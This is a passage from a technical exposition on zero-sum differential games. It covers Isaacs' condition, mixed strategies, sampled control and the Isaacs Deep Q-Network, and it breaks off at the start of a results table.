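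The notation differs because the strategies differ. Some pairs of non-anticipative strategies cannot be played against each other. Suppose the protagonist's rule is to copy the disturbance, u = v, while the disturbance's rule is v = −1 if u ≥ 0 and v = 1 if u < 0. No pair of commands satisfies both rules. Buckdahn and colleagues, like Li and Li, avoid this by adding a delay. They divide time into intervals, and a player's control in one interval depends only on what the opponent did before that interval began. Any two such strategies produce exactly one pair of control signals. In Li and Li's definition of the upper and lower values, the player who chooses second can also use a finer division of time, and so can react faster.

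### The theorem and who proved it

The main theorem needs these assumptions, in addition to Isaacs' condition:

- Both sets of allowed controls are compact.
- The function f is bounded and uniformly continuous, and it is Lipschitz in x with one constant for all controls. That is, the speed changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state.
- The final cost g is bounded and Lipschitz.

Then V⁺ = V⁻, and this common value is the only bounded, uniformly continuous viscosity solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. Both examples below use the unbounded cost g(x) = x. The result still applies because f is bounded, so the state can only travel a limited distance in time T, and changing g beyond that distance does not affect the game.

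Proving this took several decades. Isaacs found the equation through what he called the "tenet of transition", now better known as Bellman's optimality principle, and applied it to particular problems. In Bernhard's account, the later work was largely an attempt to define the strategies properly. In 1961, Wendell Fleming took limits of games in which the players' controls are constant over short intervals. Emilio Roxin, Pravin Varaiya, and Robert Elliott and Nigel Kalton developed non-anticipative strategies around 1970. Nikolai Krasovskii and Andrei Subbotin used policies that depend on the current time and state, and extended what counts as a solution of a differential equation so that these policies could be discontinuous. According to *Viscosity solutions and programmed iteration method for Isaacs equation*, they characterised the value by stability conditions.

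Each of these approaches gave a proof that a value exists, but it was unclear whether the values were the same. Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions then introduced viscosity solutions, and in 1984 Lawrence Evans and Panagiotis Souganidis proved that the value of a differential game is a viscosity solution of the Isaacs equation. The equation has only one such solution, so the different definitions of value must agree. Subbotin had meanwhile developed generalised solutions called minimax solutions, which coincide with viscosity solutions (Yegorov and Dower, 2017, *Perspectives on characteristics based curse-of-dimensionality-free numerical approaches for solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations*).

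### The squared-difference game

Li and Li use a very simple game to show that a value can fail to exist without Isaacs' condition. The state is one number, both controls lie in [−1, 1], and

dx/dt = (u − v)², x(0) = 0, cost x(T).

This is the bracing game played at every instant, with each player's range lengthened from 1 to 2. The theorem's other assumptions hold once g is cut off as above.

The Hamiltonian is p(u − v)². For p > 0, the worst disturbance against u is the end of the interval farther from it, which gives p(1 + |u|)². The protagonist minimizes this by choosing u = 0, so H⁺ = p. If the disturbance moves first, the protagonist copies it, so H⁻ = 0. The functions V⁺ = x + T − t and V⁻ = x both have gradient 1 in x, so the case p > 0 applies, and they solve the two equations. Starting from x = 0 at time 0, the upper value is T and the lower value is 0.

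Holding u = 0 guarantees the upper value. The protagonist can keep the cost close to the lower value by copying the disturbance with a small delay. If the disturbance jumps between −1 and 1 twenty times in a run and the protagonist copies it one millisecond late, starting from u = 0, each jump adds 0.004 to the cost and the start adds at most 0.001. The total is at most 0.081, however long the run. A disturbance that switched more often would add more to the cost, but it has to fix its signal before the protagonist chooses the delay, so the protagonist can choose a shorter one.

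If the cost is −x(T) instead, as in the reversed bracing game, the upper value is 0 and the lower value is −T.

Alternating best responses behave as they did in the bracing game. If the protagonist starts with u = 0 throughout, the disturbance's first reply makes the cost T. After that, both players keep switching between −1 and 1, and the cost alternates between 0 and 4T. If the starting policy varies over time, the best responses at each instant are independent of those at other instants, and the disturbance first replies with v(t) = −1 wherever u(t) is positive and v(t) = 1 wherever it is negative. In later rounds both players only reverse the signs of this pattern, so their signals always change sign at the times when the first policy crossed zero.

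A similar chase can happen within a single run. Suppose each player makes its best reply to the other's command from a short time ε earlier. Once both commands have reached ±1, each command switches sign every 2ε. The commands are equal half the time and opposite the other half, so x grows at an average rate of 2. The protagonist's cost is about 2T, twice what it could have guaranteed by holding u = 0.

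### The angle game

In the squared-difference game, the protagonist has a sensible compromise, the middle of the interval. On a circle there is no middle. Let u and v be angles without any limits, and let

dx/dt = cos(u − v), x(0) = 0, cost x(T).

The disturbance's best reply is to point the same way as the protagonist, and the protagonist's best reply is to point the opposite way. Whichever player moves second can make its best reply, so H⁺ = |p| and H⁻ = −|p|. The solutions are V⁺ = x + (T − t) and V⁻ = x − (T − t). The upper value is therefore T, the lower value is −T, and the gap is 2T.

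Every protagonist policy here has a worst-case cost of T, including those that alternating best responses produce. As in the sine game, the cost under alternating best responses switches between the two values, here T and −T.

### Controls that enter in separate terms

The simplest way to satisfy Isaacs' condition is to have no term that contains both controls. If f(x, u, v) = f₁(x, u) + f₂(x, v), and any running cost splits in the same way, then the Hamiltonian is a function of u plus a function of v. Each player optimises its own part, so the minimum and maximum can be taken in either order. The control sets need not be convex, so this covers a motor that can only be on or off.

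Platzer's airship is an example. Its position x in the plane follows

dx/dt = w + 0.75u + 0.5v,

where w is the steady wind, u is the propeller's direction and power, and v is turbulence. Both u and v are vectors of length at most 1. The best propeller setting points against the gradient p and contributes −0.75|p|, while the worst turbulence points along p and contributes 0.5|p|. In either order, the Hamiltonian is p·w − 0.25|p|.

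Suppose that the air is otherwise still and the cost is the airship's distance from a mooring mast at time T. The equation then has the solution

V(t, x) = max(|x| − 0.25(T − t), 0),

with the mast at x = 0. The airship can close in at a net speed of 0.25 whatever the turbulence does. From 3 units away with 8 time units left, it can guarantee a final distance of 1.

Pursuit games usually separate in the same way, because each player's control moves only that player. As Bernhard points out, these games then satisfy Isaacs' condition automatically.

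### Hamiltonians that are convex in u and concave in v

H⁺ and H⁻ can also be equal when the Hamiltonian contains products of the two controls. By Sion's minimax theorem, H⁺ = H⁻ if the Hamiltonian is continuous, convex in u and concave in v, and both control sets are convex and compact.

Take a motor whose strength varies, perhaps because its supply voltage is unsteady:

dx/dt = (1 + v/2)u, with u and v in [−1, 1].

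The disturbance can set the motor's strength, 1 + v/2, anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The Hamiltonian p(1 + v/2)u is linear in each control separately, so the theorem applies. For p > 0, the protagonist runs the motor at full reverse, u = −1, and the disturbance makes it as weak as possible, v = −1. Neither can do better by changing its control alone, so the min-max and max-min of the Hamiltonian both equal −p/2.

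This condition restricts f because p can have either sign. If f is convex but not affine in u, then p·f is convex in u for positive p and concave for negative p. So unless the sign of p is known in advance, f usually has to be affine in u, and the same holds for v. Curvature is easier to allow in the running cost, since p does not multiply it. For example, the running cost u² + 4uv − v² is convex in u and concave in v for every p.

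The angle game shows why the sets of controls also matter. Here cos(u − v) is the dot product of the unit vectors in the directions u and v. It is linear in each vector, but the players must choose from the unit circle, which is not convex. If both could also choose vectors inside the circle, as the airship can, either player could choose the zero vector and keep x from moving, so the value of the game would be 0. The gap of 2T exists only because neither player can choose a shorter vector.

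### Do real machines satisfy the condition?

There is a good reason to expect Isaacs' condition in mechanical models. Forces add. If the motors produce one force and the wind another, their sum determines the acceleration. Dividing by the machine's inertia does not mix the two controls, even if the inertia depends on the joint angles. Many robot models have the form

dx/dt = f₀(x) + G₁(x)u + G₂(x)v,

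where the matrices G₁ and G₂ describe how each player's forces act in the current state. If the running cost also penalises u and v in separate terms, the condition holds. Drag from a gust causes no difficulty either, provided it depends on the gust and the machine's speed but not on the current command.

Isaacs' condition can hold even when the policy and the disturbance share an actuator. Suppose a motor's torque rises with u + v, through an amplifier that saturates at high input. Whatever the gradient of the value function, one player wants as much torque as possible and the other as little. Each player's best input is therefore at an extreme, regardless of the other's choice, so the saturation does not create a gap between the min-max and the max-min.

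Isaacs' condition can fail with a shared actuator when the actuator's effect falls and then rises as its input increases, or the reverse. This happened in the squared-action game, and it can happen with aerodynamic surfaces. The force on a fin depends on the difference between the fin's angle and the gust's direction. At small angles, lift is roughly proportional to this difference, so the effects of the two controls add, but part of the drag grows with its square, as in the squared-difference game.

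The designer's cost can also create the coupling. Consider a motor whose speed x changes in proportion to the electric current. The protagonist commands a current u and the disturbance adds a current v, both in [−1, 1], so dx/dt = u + v. The designer penalises heat, which grows with the square of the total current, and also charges c for each unit of final speed, with c ≥ 0. The total cost is

∫ (u + v)² dt + c x(T).

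The value's gradient in x is always c, so the Hamiltonian is c(u + v) + (u + v)². If the disturbance moves first, the protagonist can make the Hamiltonian 0 by choosing u = −v. The disturbance can keep it from going below 0 by choosing v = 1, because the total current u + v then cannot be negative. So H⁻ = 0.

If the protagonist moves first, the worst disturbance is at one end of its range. For c < 2, the best command is u = −c/2, which makes the two ends equally bad and gives H⁺ = 1 − c²/4. For c ≥ 2, the best command is u = −1, and H⁺ = 0. Starting from x = 0, the gap is T when c = 0 and 0.75T when c = 1, and it disappears when c reaches 2. At that point the penalty on speed outweighs the heating, and no disturbance is worse than one that pushes the speed up.

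This example also shows that Isaacs' condition is sufficient but not necessary for a game to have a value. The condition must hold for every gradient p, and the motor's Hamiltonian fails it for |p| < 2. But with c = 3 no such gradient occurs in the game, and the game has a value. In a game with a curved final cost, the gradient changes from state to state, so the order of moves may matter near a target, where the cost is flat, but not far from it.

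The designer can remove the gap by changing the cost. If the penalty is u² instead of (u + v)², the controls separate and Isaacs' condition holds for every c. So whether the machine satisfies the condition depends on the machine's model, including the cost and the allowed controls.

### A value is not yet a pair of feedback policies

Isaacs' condition guarantees that the upper and lower values are equal. An engineer also needs a policy that maps the current state to a command. Ideally, the game has a saddle point in such feedback policies, u\*(t, x) and v\*(t, x).

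If the value V is smooth, its gradient supplies such a pair. At each time and state, let u\* and v\* be a saddle point of the Hamiltonian with p = ∇V. When the protagonist uses u\*, then against any disturbance V changes along the path at the rate

∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V, u\*, v) ≤ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V, u\*, v\*) = 0.

V therefore never rises during the run, so the final cost is at most the value at the start. By the same argument, V never falls when the disturbance uses v\*. The only other requirement is that the differential equation still has a solution under these policies.

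Patil, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Minimizing Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Game via Path Integral Control*, prove a version for systems with random noise. Both controls enter linearly, and the running cost contains ½uᵀR₁u − ½vᵀR₂v, where R₁ and R₂ are positive definite matrices that set the price of each player's effort. If a smooth solution of the Isaacs equation exists, the saddle-point policies are

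u\* = −R₁⁻¹G₁ᵀ∇V and v\* = R₂⁻¹G₂ᵀ∇V.

Their theorem does not guarantee that a smooth solution exists. They obtain one when the noise covariance is a positive multiple of G₁R₁⁻¹G₁ᵀ − G₂R₂⁻¹G₂ᵀ, because a logarithmic change of variables then makes the equation linear. This condition requires the noise to act through the same channels as the controls. With a single channel, it also requires the protagonist to produce more force than the disturbance for the same effort penalty.

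Without smoothness or noise, there may be a value but no exact saddle point in feedback policies. For example, suppose the airship moves along a straight line in still air, with dx/dt = 0.75u + 0.5v and both controls in [−1, 1]. It starts at its mark, x = 0, and the running cost is |x|. Isaacs' condition holds because u and v enter in separate terms. The value is 0 because the non-anticipative strategy u = −(2/3)v cancels the turbulence and keeps the airship on its mark.

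But that strategy depends on the current turbulence, while a feedback policy depends only on the time and the position. At x = 0 a feedback policy gives one command for each time t, and that command can cancel only one strength of turbulence, so no feedback policy can guarantee a cost of 0. A proportional policy, u = −kx limited to [−1, 1], comes close. Against constant full turbulence the airship settles where 0.75kx = 0.5, at x = 2/(3k), and no turbulence can drive it further from 0. The cost of a run of length T is therefore less than 2T/(3k), which is under 0.07 for k = 100 and T = 10. Raising the gain k always lowers the guaranteed cost, but never to 0.

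The limit of these policies uses full power towards the mark on either side and no power at x = 0. It does not help if we require ordinary solutions, because the differential equation has none under full turbulence to the right. The airship cannot stay at 0, because its speed there would be 0.5, and it cannot leave to the right, because the propeller would push it back at a speed of 0.25. Krasovskii and Subbotin's broader definition of a solution allows the airship to stay on its mark, so the policy achieves the value in their framework.

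Bernhard notes that many games need discontinuous feedback policies of this kind, which makes it hard to decide which policies to allow. He cites a lemma by Leonard Berkovitz that applies to any feedback policy that produces well-defined motion. The worst feedback disturbance against such a policy does no more harm than the worst signal v(t) that depends on time alone, provided the disturbance's allowed policies include all such signals. An engineer can therefore test a finished controller by searching over disturbance signals instead of disturbance policies.

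Computing the controller is harder because the optimal policies usually depend on the gradient of V. A numerical method can approximate V closely and still give poor commands if the gradient of its approximation is wrong. In 2015 Bernhard put the practical limit for solving such games at three or four state dimensions, counting time as one of them, except for games with linear dynamics and quadratic cost.

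## Randomising over short time intervals

In the squared-action game, a coin toss removed the whole gap because the disturbance had to choose before it could see the result. In continuous time, the disturbance can learn the result during the run. Suppose that in the angle game, dx/dt = cos(u − v), the protagonist draws one angle at the start and keeps it. The disturbance observes dx/dt and can work out u after trying two different angles. It then sets v = u, and the cost is close to T, as if the protagonist had announced its angle.

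The protagonist can avoid this by drawing again before the disturbance can use what it has learned. The run is divided into intervals of length h. At the start of each interval, both players independently draw controls and hold them until the interval ends. Each player may see all earlier draws but not the other's current one. Drawing the whole list of controls in advance and keeping it secret would have the same effect, so this is still a mixed strategy, but over policies that change from interval to interval.

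### How the randomness averages out

In one interval the state moves by about h f(x, u, v). If h is small, the players draw many times before x changes much, so by the law of large numbers the state moves at nearly the mean rate

f̄(x, μ, ν) = ∫∫ f(x, u, v) μ(du) ν(dv),

where μ is the protagonist's distribution over controls and ν is the disturbance's.

In the angle game, if the protagonist draws its angle uniformly from the circle in each interval, the difference u − v is also uniform, whatever the disturbance does. Its cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/2. Each of the T/h intervals adds variance h²/2, so x(T) has mean 0 and variance Th/2. For T = 10, the standard deviation of x(T) is 0.71 with h = 0.1 and 0.07 with h = 0.001. With a curved cost such as x(T)², the expected cost would be Th/2, which tends to 0 as h shrinks.

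Fleming and Hernández-Hernández, in *Mixed Strategies for Deterministic Differential Games*, use two time scales. At the start of each coarse interval, of length k, a player chooses a distribution based on the current state, then draws from it m times during the interval. Compared with the averaged game on the same coarse intervals, the protagonist loses at most a constant times k plus a constant times 1/√m, plus a tolerance it can make arbitrarily small. The first term arises because the distribution stays fixed while the state changes, and the second because the average of m draws only approximates the distribution's mean. For small k and large m, the two players' strategies form an approximate saddle point. The distributions depend only on the time and the current state, so a controller can use them as feedback.

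### Why min and max now commute

The one-step argument for Isaacs' condition needs only one change. In each short interval, the players now choose μ and ν, and the cost is the mean of V(t + h, x + h f(x, u, v)). Expanding to first order in h gives

∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V) = 0, with V(T, x) = g(x),

where

H(x, p) = min over μ of max over ν of ∫∫ p·f(x, u, v) μ(du) ν(dv).

The double integral is bilinear in μ and ν, and the distributions over a compact control set form a compact convex set. If f is continuous, the min-max therefore equals the max-min by Sion's theorem, so Isaacs' condition holds once distributions replace controls.

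Fleming derived this equation in 1964 from a discrete-time game with simultaneous choices, before viscosity solutions existed. According to Fleming and Hernández-Hernández, the limit he found is the same function as the modern value.

### The mixed values of the two games

In the squared-difference game, dx/dt = (u − v)², the mean rate depends only on each player's mean and mean square:

E[(u − v)²] = E[u²] − 2 E[u] E[v] + E[v²].

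If the disturbance chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability, its mean is 0 and its mean square is 1. The state then rises at an average rate of at least 1, whatever the protagonist does. If the protagonist holds u = 0, no disturbance can make the state rise faster than 1. The mixed value is therefore T, the same as the upper value, so the protagonist gains nothing by randomising, as in the bracing game.

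With the cost −x(T), the roles are reversed, so the protagonist tosses the coin and the disturbance holds v = 0. The state again climbs at an average rate of 1, so the mixed value is −T, the same as the lower value. Since H(x, p) = p for either sign of p, the mixed value for any final cost g is g(x + T − t).

This formula also applies when the goal is for the state to finish at a target. Let the cost be |x(T) − T|. A disturbance that knows a pure policy can copy its commands and keep x at 0, which gives a cost of T. Suppose instead that the protagonist tosses the coin whenever x is below t and holds u = 0 whenever x is above t. The coin makes x increase at an average rate of at least 1, and u = 0 limits the rate to 1, so x finishes close to T for small h and the mixed value is 0.

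In the angle game, either player can make the mean of cos(u − v) zero by drawing an angle uniformly, whatever the other does, so the mixed value is 0. Choosing between two opposite directions with equal probability has the same effect. The value was also 0 in the previous section, where both players could also choose vectors inside the circle. The two values match because a mixture of directions has an average vector inside the circle.

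| dx/dt | Cost | Lower value | Mixed value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u − v)² | x(T) | 0 | T | T |
| (u − v)² | −x(T) | −T | −T | 0 |
| (u − v)² | distance of x(T) from T | 0 | 0 | T |
| cos(u − v) | x(T) | −T | 0 | T |

Fleming and Hernández-Hernández use a smaller version of the angle game, with dx/dt = uv and both controls restricted to −1 and 1. They correctly give H = 0 and H⁻ = −|p|, but print H⁺ = 0 where it should be |p|, because whichever u the protagonist picks, the disturbance can choose the sign of v that makes p·uv positive.

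A game can also have a value between the two pure ones when the players don't randomise. Fleming and Hernández-Hernández mention a model by Kaise and Sheu in which the advantage of moving second alternates between the players. If each player had it for half of every short period, the squared-difference game with cost x(T) would have the value T/2, instead of the mixed value T.

### From the averaging argument to a theorem

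Buckdahn and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem in 2011, using the delayed strategies from the previous section. In every interval, each player receives a private random number, uniform between 0 and 1, which can generate any distribution over its controls. The player's control can depend on this number and on everything that both players drew and did in earlier intervals. Given that past, the two players' controls within an interval are independent. The proof needs this independence because otherwise the mean of f would not be the double integral in H.

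For a fixed division of time, they define an upper and a lower value and show that both satisfy a dynamic programming principle, which links the value at one division point to the value at the next. Both values are deterministic, even though the strategies are random, and both are Lipschitz with a constant that does not depend on the division. As the longest interval shrinks to zero, the two values converge to the same limit, which is the unique viscosity solution of the equation above.

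Relaxed controls give a shorter derivation of the same equation. A relaxed control assigns a probability distribution to each time, and the state moves at the mean rate f̄ by definition. *A Zero-Sum Electromagnetic Evader-Interrogator Differential Game with Uncertainty* (Banks and Hu, 2011) traces the idea to work by Young, McShane and others on the calculus of variations in the 1940s. Buckdahn and colleagues note that relaxed controls would give the same value, but they wanted each player to use actual controls from its own set.

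With only one player, a relaxed control needs no randomness, because rapid switching on a fixed schedule produces nearly the same motion. In a game, a disturbance that knows the schedule can follow it, so the protagonist needs randomness to hide its current control. In the angle game, for example, a protagonist that sweeps evenly around the circle uses all angles equally, but a disturbance that turns with it keeps cos(u − v) at 1.

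Krasovskii and Subbotin had already studied deterministic games without Isaacs' condition. In their approach, a player chooses its distribution based on the system's observed position, whereas the strategies of Buckdahn and colleagues respond to the opponent's earlier controls. The positional approach is closer to ordinary feedback control, where the controller can measure the system's state but often not the disturbance.

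In *Value in Mixed Strategies for Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Games without Isaacs Condition* (2014), Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix extended the theorem to systems with random noise. The players' draws are independent of the noise, and each player reveals its draw only at the end of the interval. If the matrix σ(x, u, v) scales the noise, the Hamiltonian gains a term that contains the mean of σσᵀ, so randomising does not average the noise away. For example, a player that flips the sign of σ at random makes the mean of σ zero but leaves σσᵀ, and so the strength of the noise, unchanged.

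Sîrbu (2013), in *On martingale problems with continuous-time mixing and values of zero-sum games*, avoids the limit over shrinking intervals. At finitely many times, each player chooses a distribution based on the state's path so far, then samples from it afresh at every instant until the next choice. No physical device could do this. Sîrbu specifies the probability law of the state through its mean rate and covariance, without constructing the sampling.

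The proof is short because a randomised strategy in the original game is a pure strategy in a game with averaged dynamics, which satisfies Isaacs' condition. The game therefore has a value, and for any ε > 0 there is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. An exact saddle point may not exist among these strategies, and a larger class might include pairs for which the state's law is not well defined.

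### How fast the players must draw

All of this assumes that the disturbance cannot respond to a draw while that draw is still in effect. Sîrbu points out that if one player can change its control much faster than the other can randomise, the faster player learns each draw immediately, and the game reverts to its pure upper and lower values.

In the angle game, the benefit disappears quickly. Suppose the protagonist redraws its angle every h seconds, and the disturbance takes δ seconds to detect and match the new angle, with δ ≤ h. The expected rate is 0 before the match and 1 after it, so the expected cost is T(1 − δ/h). This equals the mixed value of 0 when h = δ, but rises to T/2 when h = 2δ and to 0.9T when h = 10δ.

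The same problem affects games in which each player chooses its own division of time. Li and Li prove that the upper and lower values converge to the same limit when both players use a common division of time whose intervals shrink, even if each has private information about the cost. When they allow strategies along every possible division, they again need an Isaacs-type condition, and they give an example showing that it is necessary.

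Shorter intervals don't help if the actuator can't keep up. In the squared-difference game with cost −x(T), the protagonist needs to toss a coin between −1 and 1. Suppose its actuator follows the command c with a lag, du/dt = (c − u)/τ. If h is much shorter than τ, the actuator averages the tosses before f squares the control, so u stays near 0, with a mean square of about h/(2τ). Against v = 0, the state then climbs at that rate instead of 1, which is only 5% of the intended rate when h = τ/10. The protagonist should therefore hold each draw for several times τ, but no longer than the disturbance's reaction time.

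If the disturbance can measure the actuator's position u and respond instantly, randomising fails for every h. The position is then part of the state, and the players' controls, c and v, enter the dynamics in separate terms. Isaacs' condition holds, so the game with lag has a value in the sense of the previous section. That value is 0, the upper value of the original game, because the disturbance can always set v equal to u.

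### A game with no value even in mixed strategies

The theorems above also assume that f is continuous in the controls. Sion and Wolfe showed in 1957 what can happen without continuity. In their game, u and v lie between 0 and 1, and the cost is

- −1 if v < u < v + 1/2,
- 0 if u = v or u = v + 1/2,
- 1 otherwise.

The protagonist therefore wants its number to exceed the disturbance's by less than 1/2. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, describe the game as a contest over two battlefields. Each player divides one unit of force between the battlefields, and the protagonist has an extra half unit fixed in the second.

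If the disturbance commits to a distribution first, the highest expected cost it can guarantee is 1/3, for example by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. If the protagonist commits first, the lowest expected cost it can guarantee is 3/7, by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. A gap of 2/21 remains even though both players can randomise.

The disturbance cannot guarantee an expected cost of more than 1/3. If it chooses numbers below 1/2 with probability at most 1/3, the protagonist can play u = 1, which has a positive cost only against those numbers, so the expected cost is at most 1/3. If the probability is greater than 1/3, some u slightly below 1/2 has at least 1/3 of the probability below it. That u has a cost of −1 against the numbers below it and at most 1 against the rest, so the expected cost is still at most 1/3. A similar argument shows that the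 protagonist cannot guarantee less than 3/7. In both arguments, the player that replies may need a number below 1/2 but closer to it than most of the opponent's choices, and it can always find one.

If a state grows at a rate equal to this cost, the players face the same choice at every instant and the gap accumulates. Even with randomisation in every interval, the upper value is 3T/7 and the lower value is T/3.

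Khan and colleagues restore an equilibrium by requiring probabilities to add up over finitely many disjoint sets but not over infinitely many. A player can then put probability just below the point 1/2 without putting it on any particular number. Every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium under this weaker rule, but in this game its cost depends on how a finite set of choices approximates the interval. The cost is 2/5 if both players can get equally close to 1/2, and 1/3 if the protagonist can get closer. The same calculation gives 3/7 if the disturbance can get closer.

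A digital controller has finitely many commands, so the game always has a mixed value if the disturbance also has finitely many choices. For example, if both players choose from the multiples of 0.01, the value is 2/5. The resolution of each player's commands determines the value here, but a model with a continuum of controls omits that resolution.

### Hiding from radar

Banks and Hu apply relaxed controls to a contest between a coated object, such as a missile, and an interrogator that tries to detect it with electromagnetic waves. The object, which is the protagonist, tries to minimise the reflected signal by using local circuits to adjust the coating's permittivity, a measure of how the material responds to an electric field. The interrogator sets the frequency and tries to maximise the reflection. Banks and Hu cite earlier work which found that an interrogator could defeat a fixed coating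 by using a frequency little more than 10% away from those the coating was designed for.

The controls interact because the reflection depends on the wave's phase change inside the coating, which is proportional to the frequency times the square root of the permittivity. The coating's magnetic permeability also drifts randomly, so the cost is the expected reflection, accumulated over time and over a range of initial permeabilities.

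Banks and Hu state that Isaacs' condition fails because the reflection is generally not quasi-convex in the permittivity and quasi-concave in the frequency. This shows only that Sion's theorem does not apply to the pure controls. They then let each player choose a probability distribution at every time and prove that this relaxed game has an exact saddle point. The proof works because the expected reflection obeys a linear equation in which the controls appear only in the source term, so the cost is linear in each player's relaxed control. Linearity also means that choices at different times do not interact, so the players in effect face a separate static game at each moment.

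Computing the saddle point is harder because the cost is not jointly continuous in the two relaxed controls. Continuity fails because rapidly switching controls can be synchronised. If u and v are always equal and switch between −1 and 1, spending half the time at each value, uv is always 1, whereas independent draws would make it average 0. Banks and Hu avoid this difficulty by giving the evader a finite list of permittivities and the interrogator a finite list of frequencies, so that each player chooses a vector of probabilities. Banks and Hu then construct approximate saddle-point strategies in feedback form.

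The model puts no limit on how fast either player can make a new random choice. In practice, the evader's circuits would have to change the coating before the interrogator could measure the reflection and retune.

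## Sampled control and the size of the time step

A digital controller reads the state, chooses a command and holds it until the next reading. In continuous time, where a command lasts only an instant, Isaacs' condition makes the order of moves irrelevant. When a command lasts for a step of length h, the player that chooses second can regain some advantage, even if the condition holds.

### How the gap depends on h

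Suppose Isaacs' condition holds and the continuous-time value V is smooth, with bounded second derivatives. If both players hold their commands for one step, then

V(t + h, x + h f(x, u, v)) = V(t, x) + h[∂V/∂t + p·f(x, u, v)] + R, with |R| ≤ Ch²,

where p is the gradient of V and C is a constant. Because V solves the Isaacs equation, the bracket has a min-max of zero and a max-min of zero. In either order of moves, the step therefore returns V(t, x) to within Ch², and the gap in one step is at most 2Ch². Over the T/h steps of a run these errors add up to at most CTh for each value, so the total gap is at most 2CTh.

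If the controls enter in separate terms, the bracket contains no product of u and v. The remainder R does contain one, because it depends on the square of the distance moved, and squaring a sum produces a cross term.

Take dx/dt = u + v, with both controls in [−1, 1], x(0) = 0 and cost x(T)². The players are equally strong, so the continuous-time value is V(t, x) = x², which is 0 at the start. In the sampled game, one step turns x² into

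(x + h(u + v))² = x² + 2hx(u + v) + h²(u + v)².

Suppose the protagonist commits first in each step. If x is within h of zero, its best command is u = −x/h, which would bring the state to zero, and the disturbance then pushes the state a distance h away. If x is further out, the protagonist pushes inwards and the disturbance outwards, both at full strength, and the state does not move. However many steps remain, the final distance is the larger of |x| and h. The upper value from x = 0 is therefore h², or 0.01 at h = 0.1. If the disturbance commits first, the protagonist cancels every push, and the lower value is 0.

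For T = 1 and h = 0.1, adding up the largest possible remainder at each step, 4h², bounds the gap by 0.4. The true gap is forty times smaller because the second-order term matters only near x = 0, and away from x = 0 the first-order term determines both commands.

If the cost is instead the distance |x| accumulated over time, the gap grows over the run. After the first step, the protagonist can't keep the state closer than h to zero, so each remaining step adds h² to the cost and the upper value is h(T − h). The lower value is still 0. For T = 1 and h = 0.1, the gap is 0.09. The derivation above does not cover this game because its value function has a kink at x = 0. For kinked value functions in general, the classical bound on the time-step error, proved by Souganidis, is only of order √h.

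All these gaps shrink to zero as h does, but in the game dx/dt = (u − v)², which fails Isaacs' condition, the gap is T for every h.

Randomising does not help the protagonist in the game with cost x(T)². If the disturbance chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability in the last step, the expected cost is at least h² whatever the protagonist does, so the mixed value equals the upper value.

Alternating best responses can keep the cost swinging widely even when h is tiny. Suppose the protagonist's policy is u = 1 in every state. The disturbance replies with v = 1, and the cost is 4T². The protagonist then switches to u = −1 in every state, which brings the cost to 0, and the disturbance switches to v = −1. For T = 1, the cost swings by 4 in a game whose gap is 0.01. A policy that ignores the state is a best response to a constant push, and under this procedure the protagonist gains nothing by correcting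 errors it doesn't currently face.

### One Q-function for both players

*Zero-Sum Positional Differential Games as a Framework for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Plaksin and Kalev, 2024) uses Isaacs' condition to avoid this cycle of responses. It starts from the positional games of Krasovskii and Subbotin, which allow discontinuous policies. The controller samples the state at a list of times and holds each command until the next sample, while the disturbance may use any signal, including one that changes between samples. The guaranteed result of a policy is its worst cost over all such signals and all sufficiently fine lists of sampling times, in the limit as the longest step shrinks to zero.

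Sampling removes the difficulty with discontinuous policies. Under full turbulence, the airship that applies full power towards its mark chatters around it, and the chatter gets smaller as the time step shrinks. If Isaacs' condition holds, neither player can improve its guarantee by remembering the past or seeing the opponent's current command.

A learning algorithm needs a version with finite steps. Let Q(t, x, u, v) be the total cost if the players use u and v for one step and play optimally afterwards. If x′ is the next state and r is the running cost of the step, the protagonist's version satisfies the min-max Bellman equation

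Q⁺(t, x, u, v) = r + min over u′ of max over v′ of Q⁺(t + h, x′, u′, v′).

The disturbance's version, Q⁻, satisfies the same equation with max-min in place of min-max. In a general game the two functions differ, and each player has to learn its own.

Plaksin and Kalev's main theorem assumes Isaacs' condition and a value function with continuous first derivatives everywhere. For any ε > 0 and any bounded region of states, sufficiently short steps allow a single function Q to satisfy both equations to within εh. The proof constructs it:

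Q(t, x, u, v) = V(t, x) + h[∂V/∂t + H(t, x, ∇V, u, v)],

where H is the Hamiltonian, including any running cost. The bracket has a min-max and a max-min of zero, so both operations return V(t, x). If each player acts on this Q, with the protagonist choosing the u whose worst case is lowest and the disturbance the v whose best reply is highest, each comes within εT of the continuous-time value. If the dynamics and the running cost separate into a part with u and a part with v, so does Q.

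For dx/dt = u + v with cost x(T)², the construction gives Q = x² + 2hx(u + v). It omits h²(u + v)², the term that causes the gap. This term is at most 4h², so ε = 4h. A protagonist acting on this Q therefore uses full thrust towards zero whenever x is not exactly zero. If the state is just right of zero, the disturbance can push the same way and move it to almost 2h left of zero. This raises the worst-case cost from h² to 4h², which still vanishes as h shrinks.

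Plaksin and Kalev show that an exact shared function does not always exist. Their example is the same game with controls restricted to −1 and 1. The protagonist can't choose u = 0, and the gap from x = 0 is 4h². They give the upper value before the last step as x² + 4h² for every x, but this is correct only at x = 0. For |x| ≥ h, the upper value is x², as in the game with interval controls.

### The Isaacs Deep Q-Network

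The algorithm extends DQN, the 2015 method that learned to play Atari games by training a network to estimate Q for each possible action. The Isaacs Deep Q-Network, or IDQN, trains one network for both players. Each player starts with random commands and gradually shifts to the ones that its rule above selects. After each step, the network adjusts its estimate towards

r + ½(min-max of Q at the next state + max-min of Q at the next state).

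Plaksin and Kalev average the two because a partly trained network need not make them equal, and they want to treat the players symmetrically. (The general formula also allows a discount factor.)

A second version, DIDQN, builds in the separation by using Q = Q₁(t, x, u) + Q₂(t, x, v). Each player then optimises its own part. In the largest test, the protagonist has 243 possible commands and the disturbance has 33. A full Q therefore needs 8,019 values in every state, one for each pair of commands, while the separated Q needs 276, one for each single command.

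They tested both versions on eight games, five from the literature on differential games and three built on MuJoCo robots:

| Game | Contest | Known value |
|---|---|---|
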